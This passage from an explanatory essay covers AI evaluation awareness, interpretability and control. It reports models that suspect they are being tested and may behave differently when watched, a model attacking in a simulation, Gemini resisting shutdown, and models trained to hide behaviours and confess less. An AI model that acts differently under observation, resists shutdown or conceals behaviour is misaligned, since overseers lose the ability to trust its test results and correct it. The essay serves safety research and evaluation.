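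If Mythos 5 had simply mistaken real people for simulated ones, correcting the mistake should have stopped the attacks, so the second finding counts against that explanation. It does not establish another explanation, because a model may state a fact correctly when asked but fail to use it while working on a task. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions that the situation is simulated.

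When AI models are tested, they now very often suspect it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. Anthropic says such suspicion makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. UK AISI saw no spontaneous attempt to sabotage safety research in tests of two earlier models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, but could not rule out that they behaved differently because they knew they were being tested.

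Passing 1,000 independent tests would normally rule out a failure rate above about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. But if the model classified 960 of them as likely tests, only the other 40 show how it behaves when it doesn't make that classification, and those 40 alone rule out only rates above about 7%. Less evidence is lost if the classification has little effect on behaviour, or if the model classifies real use as a likely test nearly as often.

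Interpretability can help to determine whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2 before its release. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed the transcript of each test, and a judge scored the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readings connected the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models.

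The model's answers alone could not have provided this information, but it does not show how far awareness of being tested changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Developers most want to know this, and as cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of it. A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better to make a good impression, or worse because it thinks nobody will get hurt. Researchers could weaken the internal pattern for "test" and see whether the model's choices change, as they did with "spider" and "ant". They would have to check that this changed nothing else, since strengthening the honesty pattern in *AuditBench* produced false confessions.

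### What explanation adds to testing

Testing may be enough for a bank whose next thousand applicants resemble its last thousand, as London argues for medicine. An explanation adds most when several possible causes fit the test results but lead to different predictions about a new situation. For example, counting past failures could not have predicted whether clearer instructions would end Gemini's resistance to shutdown. Confusion and a drive for self-preservation both fitted the resistance, but only confusion gave reason to expect that clearer instructions would end it.

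In November 2026, OpenAI measured a drop in one model's performance on some tasks but did not find the exact cause. Such a measurement is good reason to expect a similar drop on similar tasks. Someone who knew the cause could also predict which other tasks would be affected, and would have a better idea of what to change.

Control has depended much less on explanation so far. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 14 behaviours into their models, and made the models far less likely to confess, without working out which neurons were responsible. UK AISI no longer routinely allows internet access in tests like the one in July, which works as a precaution whatever the reason for the attacks. Some interpretability researchers hope for finer control. The University of Oxford's *Survey explores how understanding AI could help make it safer* (2026) describes a review of the field by researchers who think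 interpretability could help people find hidden behaviours and correct what models have learned, but do not consider it a solution to AI safety on its own.

Developers who change a model by training mostly rely on tests to find out whether the change worked. If the model behaves differently when it detects signs of a test, they could wrongly conclude that they have fixed a fault that remains in ordinary use. An explanation of what the training changed could reveal the mistake if it were accurate enough to show whether the fault was gone or only suppressed during tests.
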